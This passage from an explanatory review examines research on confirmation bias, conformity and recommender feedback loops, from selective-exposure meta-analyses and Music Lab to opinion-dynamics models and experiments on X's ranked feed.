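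At the end of the first session, the students could take as many M&Ms as they liked while the experimenter's back was turned. The three groups took similar amounts. One handful of sweets is a crude measure of eating habits, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people who change their ratings also change their behaviour.

The longest-lasting effect comes from a visual task in *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Participants classified patterns of dots as radial (like the spokes of a wheel) or concentric (like rings), though many of the patterns were spirals between the two. On each of 450 trials, they saw the supposed choice of a partner in the next room. A computer generated these choices, and in one group it put the boundary between the two categories at a spiral angle of 60 degrees instead of the natural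 45.

After about an hour and a half, the participants' own boundary had moved from 46 to 56 degrees, while the boundary of people who trained alone did not change. Zhan and colleagues retested 17 participants six weeks later without showing them a partner's choices, and the boundary was still at 56 degrees. Even people who had practised for days with correct answers moved by about 6 degrees, though the researchers tested them only immediately after training.

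This influence may have lasted longer than the influence on faces because of repetition. The students who rated faces saw one group rating for each face, whereas Zhan and colleagues' participants saw hundreds of choices that all followed the same rule. Feeds also repeat opinions, but while people have no reason to defend a boundary between spokes and rings, many users have a strong reason to defend their political views.

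## When does confirmation bias protect an opinion, and when does it strengthen it?

Confirmation bias protects an opinion when contrary information moves a person less than equally good supporting information would. It strengthens an opinion when the person ends up more convinced than before. Experiments provide fair evidence of protection, though the effect is moderate. People also become more convinced when others agree with them. Opposing views seldom make people more convinced of their original opinion, an effect researchers call backfire, although a well-known experiment on Twitter did find it.

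Confirmation bias can act on a recommendation at three stages. Suppose the bookshop shows Mira a critical review of the novel she prefers. She may skip the review, or read it and give it little weight. If she has already bought the novel, she may defend her purchase whatever the review says.

### Choosing what to open

Psychologists call the tendency to choose information that fits one's existing views selective exposure. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies of it, which had just under 8,000 participants in total. In a typical study, people stated an opinion or made a decision, then chose what to read from a list of titles, half of which supported their position.

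On average, participants preferred the supporting titles by 0.36 standard deviations. When participants had to pick one of two items, Hart and colleagues calculated this effect size by dividing the logarithm of the odds of picking the supporting one by 1.81. Reversing the calculation turns 0.36 into odds of about 1.9 to 1, so 66% of people would pick the supporting item. Dolores Albarracín similarly told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

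The table converts other results in the same way. The percentages are only a guide, because participants in many of the studies chose among more than two items or gave ratings.

| Situation | Effect size | Share who would pick the supporting item |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to people's values, such as abortion | 0.51 | 72% |
| Other issues | 0.24 | 61% |
| Low confidence in the opinion | 0.45 | 69% |
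| High confidence in the opinion | 0.23 | 60% |
| No supporting or opposing information beforehand, or equal amounts | 0.38 | 67% |
| Mostly opposing information beforehand | 0.27 | 62% |
| Mostly supporting information beforehand | 0.16 | 57% |
| Opposing information more useful for a task | −0.39 | 33% |

The last row covers people who needed to know the other side's arguments, for example to prepare for a debate. It rests on only 11 groups of participants, but it shows that people can set the bias aside when they have a use for the information.

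Confidence seems to have a different effect on what people choose to read than on whether they change their answers. In the inkblot experiment by Szymanski and colleagues, confident people were less likely to change their answers. In the meta-analysis, they were more willing to read the other side, perhaps because they expected to refute it. Results vary between individual studies, though. In two experiments by Inge Brechan, one of Hart's co-authors, confident participants preferred supporting information more strongly than less confident ones did.

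For political issues, Frimer (2017) gives the meta-analysis's effect size as 0.46, which corresponds to about 70% of people choosing the item that supports their view. In Frimer's own research, most people on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate gave up a chance to win money to avoid reading the other side's views.

Most of the results in the meta-analysis come from studies of students in laboratories, and half date from 1981 or earlier. On a website, software narrows the options before users choose. Hart and colleagues cite a 1965 review by Jonathan Freedman and David Sears, which found strong selective exposure in everyday settings and attributed it mainly to people's surroundings containing more information that agreed with them. A recommender system that predicts from past choices could likewise show people more information that agrees with them, even if they have no confirmation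 bias.

In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2023) compared the search results people saw with the ones they followed during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. The news sources people chose matched their political identity more closely than the ones Google had shown them.

Users' preference for views they share can reverse when they can reply. PsyPost's *The confrontation effect revealed* describes field studies in which researchers used Facebook's advertising system to show liberals and conservatives posts about gun control, Obamacare and Donald Trump, and outrage at opposing views drove engagement. Buder et al. (2023), in *Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias*, found that people in a discussion forum were more likely to reply to comments they disagreed with.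 In Donati and Song's study, critical comments on Facebook likewise brought out defenders of the organisation. A service that counts replies as interest will treat these users as wanting more of what annoys them, although they may reply without intending to weigh the argument.

The format of opposing material may also matter. Wimmer et al. (2026) compared expository texts with true stories and suggest that exposition may work better for getting readers to consider something that challenges their beliefs.

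### Weighing what it says

In *Confirmation Bias in the Utilization of Others' Opinion Strength*, Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020) tested what people do with an opinion they cannot avoid seeing. Participants looked at photographs of 175 houses and judged whether each was on the market for more or less than a displayed price, betting between 1 and 60 cents on each answer. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw each house again with their own answer and bet, followed by those of a partner they had met before the experiment. They could then change their bet but not their answer. A computer had generated the partner's responses so that the partner agreed with them half of the time.

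The 31 participants in the analysis raised their bets by an average of 7.94 cents when the partner agreed and lowered them by 3.57 cents when the partner disagreed. The decrease after disagreement was not significantly larger than the slight change in bets on the few trials that hid the partner's answer.

Bayes' rule implies that disagreement should change Mira's confidence slightly more than agreement does. If she is 60% sure of an answer, and her partner's opinion is strong enough to multiply or divide her odds by 1.5, agreement should raise her confidence to 69% and disagreement should lower it to 50%. Bets measure confidence only roughly, but it is hard to see why a reasonable person would react more than twice as strongly to agreement.

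Kappes and colleagues mainly studied whether people respond to how strongly a partner holds an opinion. They found that, controlling for the participant's first bet, the partner's bet correlated with the participant's final bet at 0.26 when the two agreed and 0.05 when they disagreed. They conclude that people ignore the strength of opinions that contradict their own.

Anchoring is another possible explanation. Seeing a high bet from the partner may raise the participant's own bet, whether or not the two agree. When they agree, a high bet is also a reason to bet more. When they disagree, it is a reason to bet less, so the two effects could cancel out. A correlation near zero is therefore compatible with people taking account of the strength of opposing opinions. The brain scans are inconclusive. Activity in a region that helps people notice errors followed the partner's bets more closely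 after agreement, but activity in a second region followed them about equally in both cases.

This objection applies less to the difference between 7.94 and 3.57 cents, because the partner's bets were about the same size in both conditions. A smaller pilot with 17 participants showed the same pattern. However, Kappes and colleagues prevented people from changing their answers, because commitment tends to make the bias stronger. They mention an earlier study that did not find the bias, in which participants could reverse their judgement, earned money for accuracy, and saw visual evidence instead of another person's opinion. Mira may therefore read a critical review more fairly before she buys the novel than after.

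Opposing opinions can also have more influence than supportive ones. In Donati and Song's survey, critical comments lowered people's opinion of the organisation, while supportive comments made no clear difference. Many participants had probably never thought about the organisation before and so had no earlier judgement to protect.

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu, Clark et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments that compared how people judge the same information when it supports their political side and when it challenges it. People judged it more favourably when it supported their side, with an average correlation of about 0.25. Liberals and conservatives were equally biased.

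Poor memory does not explain the bias. Participants in the house-price experiment remembered their partner's bets equally well whether the partner had agreed or disagreed with them. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?*, a summary of a meta-analysis and further experiments, reports that people often examine opposing information carefully and remember it fairly well, so they may know the other side's arguments and still reject them.

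### Defending a choice already made

In the picture experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people reversed 14.1% of their choices immediately and 32.5% after a short delay, so recent choices were probably harder to change. Zhu and colleagues advise marketers not to recommend something right after a customer has made a similar decision.

The participants could only keep a choice or reverse it, so someone who came to like their first loveseat more after seeing the votes would give the same response as someone who ignored the votes. The experiment can therefore show that having just made a choice protects a preference, but not that opposing votes strengthen it.

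People may hold on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, who asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after the researchers told them the scores were invented, students given high scores rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did. If the same holds for shopping, admitting that a product's ratings were fake may not undo the impression they made.

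### Recommendations that contradict the user

If people avoid opposing information, software could recommend it to them. Christina Schwind, Jürgen Buder and Friedrich Hesse tested this idea, and Hesse presented the results in a lecture, *Augmented Knowledge Communication Spaces* (2011). Participants saw arguments on a controversial issue and chose one to examine further. The system recommended an argument that matched their opinion, one that contradicted it, or none. Participants then wrote an essay.

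Contradicting recommendations reduced the participants' preference for arguments on their own side. This is weak evidence of open-mindedness, since people may just have clicked on whatever the system recommended. The essays are more informative. The three groups, with 89 people in total, differed in the share of new arguments they used, and according to Hesse, the contradicting recommendations made people think about the issue more thoroughly. The lecture's statistics imply that the type of recommendation accounted for about 7% of the variation in that share. The difference in the total number of arguments was slightly smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

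Participants seem to have disliked recommendations that opposed their views, judging by the title of Schwind, Buder and Hesse's (2011) conference paper, *I will do it, but i don't like it*. *Factors in Recommending Contrarian Content* (2017) cites earlier research in which merely displaying opposing content had a negative emotional effect. A service that ranks items by how much users like them would soon stop making such recommendations, even if users learned a lot from them.

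In *The Case for Preference-Inconsistent Recommendations*, Schwind and Buder (2014) conclude from their experiments that recommending information that conflicts with people's preferences makes them choose and evaluate information more evenly. Zhu and colleagues point out, however, that the recommendations looked like search results and did not appear to come from other people. Participants therefore faced no pressure to agree with a crowd, which may have made the opposing arguments easier to consider.

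### Do opposing views backfire?

In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues reported the best-known evidence that opposing views can strengthen an opinion. They surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Each day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, media organisations and other opinion leaders on the opposing side. About 1,200 people completed the study.

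Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by an average of 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers estimated a shift of 0.60 points for those who followed the account and paid full attention to its messages. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance.

The experiment lasted a month and took place in people's real feeds, which makes it hard to dismiss. But it doesn't show that opposing views generally backfire. Only Republicans moved significantly, and the messages came from prominent partisans whom many of them already disliked. Republicans may have reacted to the people in their feeds more than to the arguments.

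Later tests found much less backfire. In an earlier experiment, conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter responded in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) by correcting politicians' claims on 52 issues for more than 10,100 participants. None of the corrections backfired. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence on contested policies in three survey experiments and found no backlash, even where theory made it most likely.

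These experiments gave participants information only once, so they do not show what a month of partisan messages would do. Ro'ee Levy's 2021 field experiment on Facebook, *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, is a closer comparison. Levy randomly offered users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. Users who received news from the other side became less hostile to the opposing party, but their political opinions did not detectably change.

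Levy used news outlets, while Bail and colleagues relied largely on politicians and commentators, whose tone is often harsher. This difference in tone may explain the different results, since hostile messages can stir up existing dislike of the other side, but neither experiment varied the tone. Overall, the evidence suggests that backfire can happen but is uncommon, and that opposing information usually persuades people a little or not at all.

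Advice may backfire more often when it is personal. *Reactance to Recommendations* reports four studies in which experts or software agents gave consumers unsolicited advice that contradicted their first impressions, and the consumers deliberately chose against it. In the picture experiment, by contrast, strangers' votes pulled people toward the majority. A vote count isn't personal advice, so it may be less likely to provoke resistance.

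Resisting opposing information also does not seem to make people turn to material that supports their own side. In Hart and colleagues' meta-analysis, people who had just seen mostly opposing information had no stronger preference for supporting information than people who had not, although dissonance theory predicts that they would.

### Yielding to one's own side

If people resist an opposing crowd but yield to a like-minded one, conformity can push them toward the position that confirmation bias already favours. *Attitudes in a Polarized World* (Repetto, 2023) describes how segregation and selective attention together keep people's views consistent and often polarized. Under these conditions, the majority a person sees usually shares their views.

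Geoffrey Cohen's 2003 paper *Party over Policy* provides strong evidence that people follow their own side. Participants judged a generous or strict welfare policy after learning which party supported it. Their attitudes depended almost entirely on their own party's position, though they denied its influence. In this case, conformity could reverse an opinion as easily as strengthen it. For example, a liberal who supports a strict welfare policy because other Democrats do has moved away from their earlier principles.

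A person's opinion hardens only in a group that already leans the same way. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Each group came from either Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, or the more conservative Colorado Springs. People from both cities gave more extreme answers afterwards, even anonymously, so wanting approval cannot be the whole explanation.

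The forum experiments by Buder et al. come closer to an online setting. People were especially likely to reply to opponents when most of the discussion agreed with them, and these replies were associated with more extreme attitudes. A like-minded majority may have encouraged people to argue, and arguing may then have strengthened their opinions.

Like-minded answers can also help people hold out against a majority. In the experiment by Wu, Liu and colleagues, software showed minority members more of these answers, which helped them resist the majority. This is the most direct evidence here that selecting what people see can protect an opinion. None of these experiments tested a commercial recommender system, so the claim that one hardens political views in the same way is an inference.

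### When discounting is reasonable

People who ignore an opposing opinion may have good reason to distrust its source. Kappes and colleagues note that other people's opinions are relatively easy to dismiss as subjective, and opinions on matters of taste often are subjective.

Moving away from a recommendation can even be rational. Suppose Mira is 60% sure that she will prefer the first of two novels, and a reader whose taste tends to be the opposite of hers recommends the second. If that reader picks the novel she would prefer only 40% of the time, the recommendation multiplies the odds in favour of her own choice by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and her confidence should rise from 60% to 69%. This would look like backfire to an observer, but it is the same calculation the bookshop's software made when it treated Raj's low rating of Novel D as a reason for Mira to read it.

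A similar argument applies to factual questions. Suppose Mira is 80% sure of an answer, and thinks another person is equally likely to be well informed (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right half the time). If the person disagrees with her, she should lower her estimate of the chance that they are well informed from 50% to 34%. If they agree, she should raise it to 60%. Over many questions, she will come to trust people who share her views, even if she has no wish to protect those views. This serves her well if she is right to be 80% sure, but if she isn't, she will learn to distrust people who could correct her.

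Reasonable doubt could explain Ditto and colleagues' results. Someone who has seen many studies find that a policy fails has some reason to doubt a new study that finds it works, but would also look biased in their experiments. Ratings of evidence for and against people's views are therefore not enough to separate reasonable doubt from a wish to be right.

Some discounting is also useful, because a person who never resisted a recommendation would follow the bad ones too. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds instead of 10 disagreed more often with an AI system's wrong predictions.

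Distrust of the source is a weaker explanation for the house-price results, because each participant had one partner who sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed. It also does not explain why the delay mattered in the picture experiment, since looking at other loveseats for a minute gives nobody a reason to trust strangers' votes more. People may have forgotten why they preferred the first picture, which would make it reasonable to rely more on others. To test this, an experimenter could remind some participants of their reasons before the second choice and remind others only of their first choice. If both reminders reduced reversals equally, that would suggest people were defending the choice more than their reasons for it.

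## What happens when a recommender learns from choices it has influenced?

When a recommender system learns from choices it has influenced, its data reflect both users' tastes and the effects of its earlier predictions. In an experimental music market, showing how often songs had been downloaded and ranking them by those counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. The effect on opinions is less clear. Recent mathematical models predict extreme opinions, separate clusters or hardly any change, depending on what researchers assume about users, and many of those assumptions have little supporting evidence.

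### The loop step by step

A feedback loop is the cycle in which recommendations change choices and those choices then train the next recommendations. In Mira's bookshop it works like this:

1. The software predicts that Mira would give Novel D a 4.
2. The page puts the novel near the top of her list, with the 4 beside it.
3. Mira buys the novel, reads it and rates it.
4. The shop stores her purchase and her rating.
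5. Engineers retrain the software on the stored data, which changes its next predictions for Mira and for readers with similar taste.

Mira might have given the novel a 3 if she had never seen the predicted rating of 4. In the joke experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, ratings moved about a third of a point for every point of error in the displayed prediction, so she may give it about 3.35 instead. The shop would then record an error of 0.65 points instead of a full point. This makes the software look more accurate than it is, and the shop can't discover the problem by checking predictions against its own records.

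An overestimate like this shrinks as the loop continues. If the software learned from Mira's 3.35 and showed that number to another reader with exactly her taste, that reader would give the novel about 3.12. Underestimates can last much longer. If the software wrongly predicts that Mira would give a novel a 2, the novel never reaches her list, so she never rates it and the software gets no new data to correct the prediction.

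Purchases are no better as evidence of taste. Suppose readers like two novels equally, but the shop lists whichever has sold more first, and the novel in first place gets 60% of their combined sales. A novel that stays in front for 1,000 combined sales will gain about 600 of them, and software that treats sales as a measure of taste will score it as preferred by three to two. One novel gets ahead of the other by luck. A novel one sale behind has a two in three chance of catching up, but a novel ten sales behind has less than a 2% chance.

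To learn that readers like the novels equally, the shop would have to swap their positions for some visitors. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) notes that engineers often try to correct a feedback loop only after launch, using logged data from that same loop.

### Music Lab

Luck of this kind is hard to study in a real market, because each song or book has only one history. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) got around this by creating several histories at once. On the study's website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any of them for free.

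The site assigned visitors to separate "worlds". According to *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009), a later analysis, 16 worlds showed visitors how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, and two did not. Eight of the 16 also sorted the songs by downloads, which made the influence stronger.

Stronger influence made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. A few songs took a larger share of the downloads, and the same song's share differed more from one world to another. Quality, judged by downloads in the worlds without counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

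In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' displayed popularity in an experiment with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not become real for the market as a whole.

People can choose a song more often without coming to like it more. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. Social influence affected which songs people tried, but had no material effect on whether they then downloaded them. In the Reddit ranking experiment by Chan and colleagues, a post's position similarly affected whether people selected it but not what they thought of it.

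Sorting the songs also changed both the counts and the songs' positions. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later experiments that separated the two effects. In one, by Abeliuk and colleagues, ranking added more to unpredictability than social influence did.

The ranking is also the part that a website controls. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a market that ranks songs by quality instead of past downloads. Social influence then makes the market predictable, because it adds to the lead of the better songs. But a site has to know the quality first, and the download data it would normally use to estimate quality have already been influenced by its earlier rankings and by other listeners' choices.

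### Does the loop narrow what people buy?

Every visitor to a Music Lab world saw the same counts, whereas a recommender system gives each customer a different list. Personal lists might spread demand across more items. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, tested this with simulated customers based on real Amazon purchase histories. With a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, a customer chose from the recommender's list. Otherwise the customer chose from a set of 40% best-sellers, 40% items they had bought before and 20% random items they had never bought. The researchers regularly retrained the recommender on the simulated purchases.

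Individual customers bought a more varied mix, while total demand became concentrated on fewer items. Both can happen at once if, for example, ten readers each buy only one genre and the software adds the same thriller to all ten lists. Each reader's purchases then become more varied, but also more like the other readers' purchases.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, added listening data from the music service Last.fm and followed individual customers over time. The gain in variety came from comparing high and low adoption rates at the end of the simulation. At any given adoption rate, individual diversity fell over time with every recommender they tried.

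It is doubtful, though, that the recommender caused the fall in diversity. The researchers found that the adoption rate mainly affected the level of diversity and had little effect on its long-term course. The cause may instead be the simulated customers' habit of returning to past purchases and best-sellers. The formula for unaided choices also has no term for whether an item suits the customer. An item's appeal depends on how popular or rare it is and on chance, and personal taste enters only through past purchases.

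### Averaging opinions and ignoring distant ones

Purchases don't directly measure opinions, so researchers studying how the feedback loop affects beliefs need a rule for how people change their minds. They usually place opinions on a scale, for example from −1 (firmly against a policy) to 1 (firmly for it).

The oldest rule is averaging, which John French proposed in 1956 and Morris DeGroot developed in 1974. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. If Mira is at 0.2, Tom at 0.8 and Lena at −0.1, and each gives all three opinions equal weight, they all reach 0.3 after one round. With unequal weights, agreement takes longer, but a connected group still reaches it under fairly mild conditions.

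Real groups often go on disagreeing, and modellers commonly account for this in two ways. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990, people always give some weight to their initial opinion. In bounded-confidence models, which date from around 2000, people ignore any opinion that is too far from their own, a crude version of confirmation bias. The outcome depends on where that limit is set. *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (2026) gives approximate thresholds for one such model. People should reach consensus if the limit is above 0.5, split into two camps if it is between about 0.33 and 0.5, and form three or more groups if it is smaller.

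With a sharp limit of 0.3, a person is influenced most by an opinion 0.29 away and not at all by one 0.31 away. Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch called this psychologically unrealistic in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme* and replaced the limit with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, so that influence fades gradually with distance.

### How small steps add up

The bell curve makes it possible to work out how a sequence of recommendations moves one user. If x is the user's opinion and c is the position of the content, the new opinion is

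x + 0.2 × w × (c − x), where w = exp(−(c − x)² / (2 × 0.3²))

With a step size of 0.2, a user who fully accepts the content moves a fifth of the way toward it. The width of 0.3 determines how quickly the weight w falls with distance. (Deffuant and colleagues leave out the 2 in the formula for the weight, which makes distant content count for even less.) Both numbers are illustrative, not estimates from data.

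When a user with an opinion of 0.2 sees content at 0.3, the distance is 0.1 and the weight is 0.946, so the opinion moves up by 0.2 × 0.946 × 0.1, or about 0.019. Content at −0.6 is 0.8 away and has a weight of only 0.029, so it moves the opinion down by about 0.005. Plain averaging, which uses a weight of 1 at every distance, would move it down by 0.16.

One item has little effect in this example, but a feed can repeat the step. The table gives the number of items needed to move the user from 0.2 to 0.7.

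| Position of each new item | With discounting | With plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 beyond the user's current opinion | 27 | 25 |
| Always 0.3 beyond the user's current opinion | 14 | 9 |
| Always at the extreme, 1 | 37 | 5 |

Extreme content shifts the user's view fastest under plain averaging, but with discounting it is the slowest of the three. The most effective content is then 0.3 beyond the user's view, which equals the width of the curve. *Emergence of polarization in a sigmoidal bounded-confidence model of opinion dynamics* (2022) uses a different smooth curve, in which influence also peaks at an intermediate distance. In these models, confirmation bias protects a user from a single large shift but does much less against a series of small ones.

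The drift occurs only if the items keep falling on the same side of the user's opinion. If they fell 0.1 below it as often as 0.1 above it, the moves would cancel out on average. The drift also requires that the user not be pulled back toward their starting opinion of 0.2. If the user returned a tenth of the way to 0.2 after each item, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, items 0.1 above their current opinion would never move it past about 0.37.

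### Why the models disagree

A recommender system can produce such a sequence without anyone intending it, if slightly stronger content gets more clicks. Whether this happens in a simulation depends heavily on what content the researchers make available. In a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues, the only articles were at the two ends of the scale, and a single user's opinion became more extreme. When Lanzetti and colleagues (2023) let articles take any position, individual opinions moved, but the spread of opinions across the population did not change.

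Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, reproduced both results with 500 simulated users. When the recommender offered only two positions, −1 and 1, users moved to the extremes. With three to nine positions, one item usually went viral and drew everyone toward it, and polarization fell most when that item was neutral. With 11 or more, opinions hardly changed when the recommender still offered users some variety. But when it offered 21 positions and was much more selective, an initially moderate population became more extreme, and the average squared opinion rose by 69%.

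They could also reverse the result, so that polarization and extremity fell, by making an item's general popularity count for more than half of its ranking score. This surprising benefit of herding depends on the model's assumption that every user watches half of a neutral video, whatever their opinion, and shifts in proportion to the amount watched. Someone who starts at 0.9 would drop to about 0.5 after one neutral video. In the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, a month of opposing messages moved Republicans by the equivalent of 0.04 on this scale, and the estimate for those who paid full attention was 0.2.

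Extremes can also emerge without a recommender. *How opinions get more extreme in an age of information abundance* (Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch, 2023) simulated a person who reads randomly chosen items, spread evenly across the opinion scale, and ignores items too far from their own opinion. The distance they tolerate shrinks as their opinion becomes more extreme, from 0.4 at neutral to 0.19 at 0.5 and 0.06 at 0.8. With ten items available, many simulated people were still moderate after 150 readings, often of the same items. With 100 available, extreme opinions were much more common.

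The reason is the same as in the drift example. When items are abundant, there is nearly always one just beyond the person's view to carry it further, whereas there is often none when items are scarce. A person who has drifted outward then ignores the moderate items that could bring them back. The effect disappeared when the limit stayed constant. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second model, in which people accept or reject arguments, using a strength of bias estimated from a survey experiment. They call the process speculative until experiments confirm it.

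This complicates the most popular remedy, showing people more varied content. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) finds that the loop pushes simulated users to the extremes, and proposes occasionally recommending items that differ from the user's opinion. How well that works depends on how strongly users discount those items. In the drift example, an item at −0.6 has about 35 times as much effect under plain averaging as with discounting.

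Another remedy is for the recommender to take account of users' social networks. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, simulated content creators who adapt to their audience. When the recommender gave users whatever was closest to their own opinion, opinions formed clusters. When it also considered their social networks, there were fewer clusters but user satisfaction was lower. The researchers define satisfaction as the closeness of content to the user's opinion, so more varied content lowers it almost by definition.

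Matching people by opinion does not always divide them, however. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) simulates people who also change whom they are connected to. In networks that eventually reached consensus, opinion-based recommendations tended to help the network avoid a highly polarized stage beforehand.

*On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models an operator who wants to bring everyone's opinion to 1. Users average their opinions with their neighbours' and respond to recommendations along a bell curve. When the operator sent everyone the same strong recommendation, the whole network could settle far from 1. Personal recommendations slightly beyond each user's view always succeeded. In the main example, the best recommendation for a user at 0.2 was about 0.47.

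The strong recommendation fails partly because of their formula, which multiplies the recommendation itself by the bell-curve weight. A recommendation that the user rejects therefore counts as roughly 0, the middle of the scale, instead of leaving the opinion where it was. For a user at 0.2, a recommendation of 0.9 counts as 0.13 and pulls the opinion down, whereas the drift example's formula would move it up a little. Gradual steering works under both formulas, so that result is more robust.

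Users may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) simulates users who click less often whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it began, which limits the drift. Real users would have to remember their earlier opinion and notice the change. This would be hard, given how few participants in the Reddit experiment noticed that a post's position had influenced them.

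### Testing the models against real opinion changes

A simulation can prove that certain assumptions are enough to produce an outcome, as when Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch showed that opinions can become extreme without a biased feed. It can also show which assumption determines the result, such as the number of positions available. It cannot show how often the outcome occurs in real life, and running it thousands of times reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) adds that fixed mathematical rules leave out how people influence one another through language.

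*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, by Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), is the broadest attempt to check such rules against data. They fitted models to 15 datasets of real opinion changes, including laboratory estimation games, US Congress voting records, a prediction market and social media posts. The models allowed that a person might attend to only one of several available opinions, or disregard it. They judged each model by how well it predicted opinion changes not used to fit it.

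Accounting for attention improved predictions on 14 of the 15 datasets, usually by far more than the choice between averaging and discounting did. In one game, participants saw an opinion from a source of known reliability. The researchers estimate that participants responded 81% of the time when the source was right in 80% of cases, and 45% of the time when it was right in 20%.

In all the fitted models, people moved toward other opinions, never away from them, over the range of distances in the data. This agrees with the experiments in which backfire was rare, though Thompson and colleagues caution that it could still occur for particular groups or topics. The data were inconclusive on whether distant opinions have less influence. Some version of a pull that changed with distance predicted better than plain averaging on 9 of the 14 datasets where the comparison was meaningful, and plain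 averaging did better on the other five.

Estimates of the strength of influence varied widely. In the controlled studies, people who responded typically moved between a fifth and two thirds of the way toward the other opinion. On the Russian social network VKontakte the figure was about 0.3%, and no model of influence predicted users' opinions noticeably better than random drift. Differences in the data must explain part of the gap. Laboratory participants see one opinion on the screen and have to respond, whereas on VKontakte the researchers knew who a user's friends were but not which posts the user had read. Still, Davidson and Ye's assumption that one neutral video moves a user nearly halfway to neutral fits the laboratory figures much better than the VKontakte figure.

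Thompson and colleagues point out that their results are predictive and do not establish cause. Friends may change their opinions together because they are alike or because they react to the same news. The models also pick which neighbour a person attends to at random, while a recommender system picks based on the person's past clicks. The models therefore test only how users respond to opinions, not the whole feedback loop. To test the loop, researchers have to change the ranking of a real feed and then survey its users about their opinions.

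## Do ranked social media feeds change political opinions?

Ranked feeds can change political opinions, though most experiments have found small effects or none. In the clearest case, people who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one on X, formerly Twitter, became slightly more conservative on policy and current events within seven weeks, while people who switched the other way did not change. Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election also had no detectable effect on attitudes. It is hard to say how much of the shift on X came from conformity, because the ranked feed showed users different posts, and those posts had far more likes.

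### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, X offered two feeds. The chronological "Following" tab showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab used a ranking algorithm that moved some of those posts up, hid others and added posts from accounts the user did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

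The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About 76% were already on the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed surveys before and after, and about 85% of them said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

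This design contains two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, about half stayed on it and the others switched to the ranked feed. Of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, about half stayed on it and the others switched to the chronological feed. The table gives the final results for all four groups. The score for Republican priorities runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for people who prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.

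| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Republican priorities | Find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | Follow a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8 | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 42.5 | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 43.3 | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
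| Ranked | Chronological | 44.3 | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved each of the three opinions about five to seven points in a conservative direction. An experiment with many survey questions will produce some shifts by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined every question on policy and current news into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction, with a range from 0.04 to 0.21, which is enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

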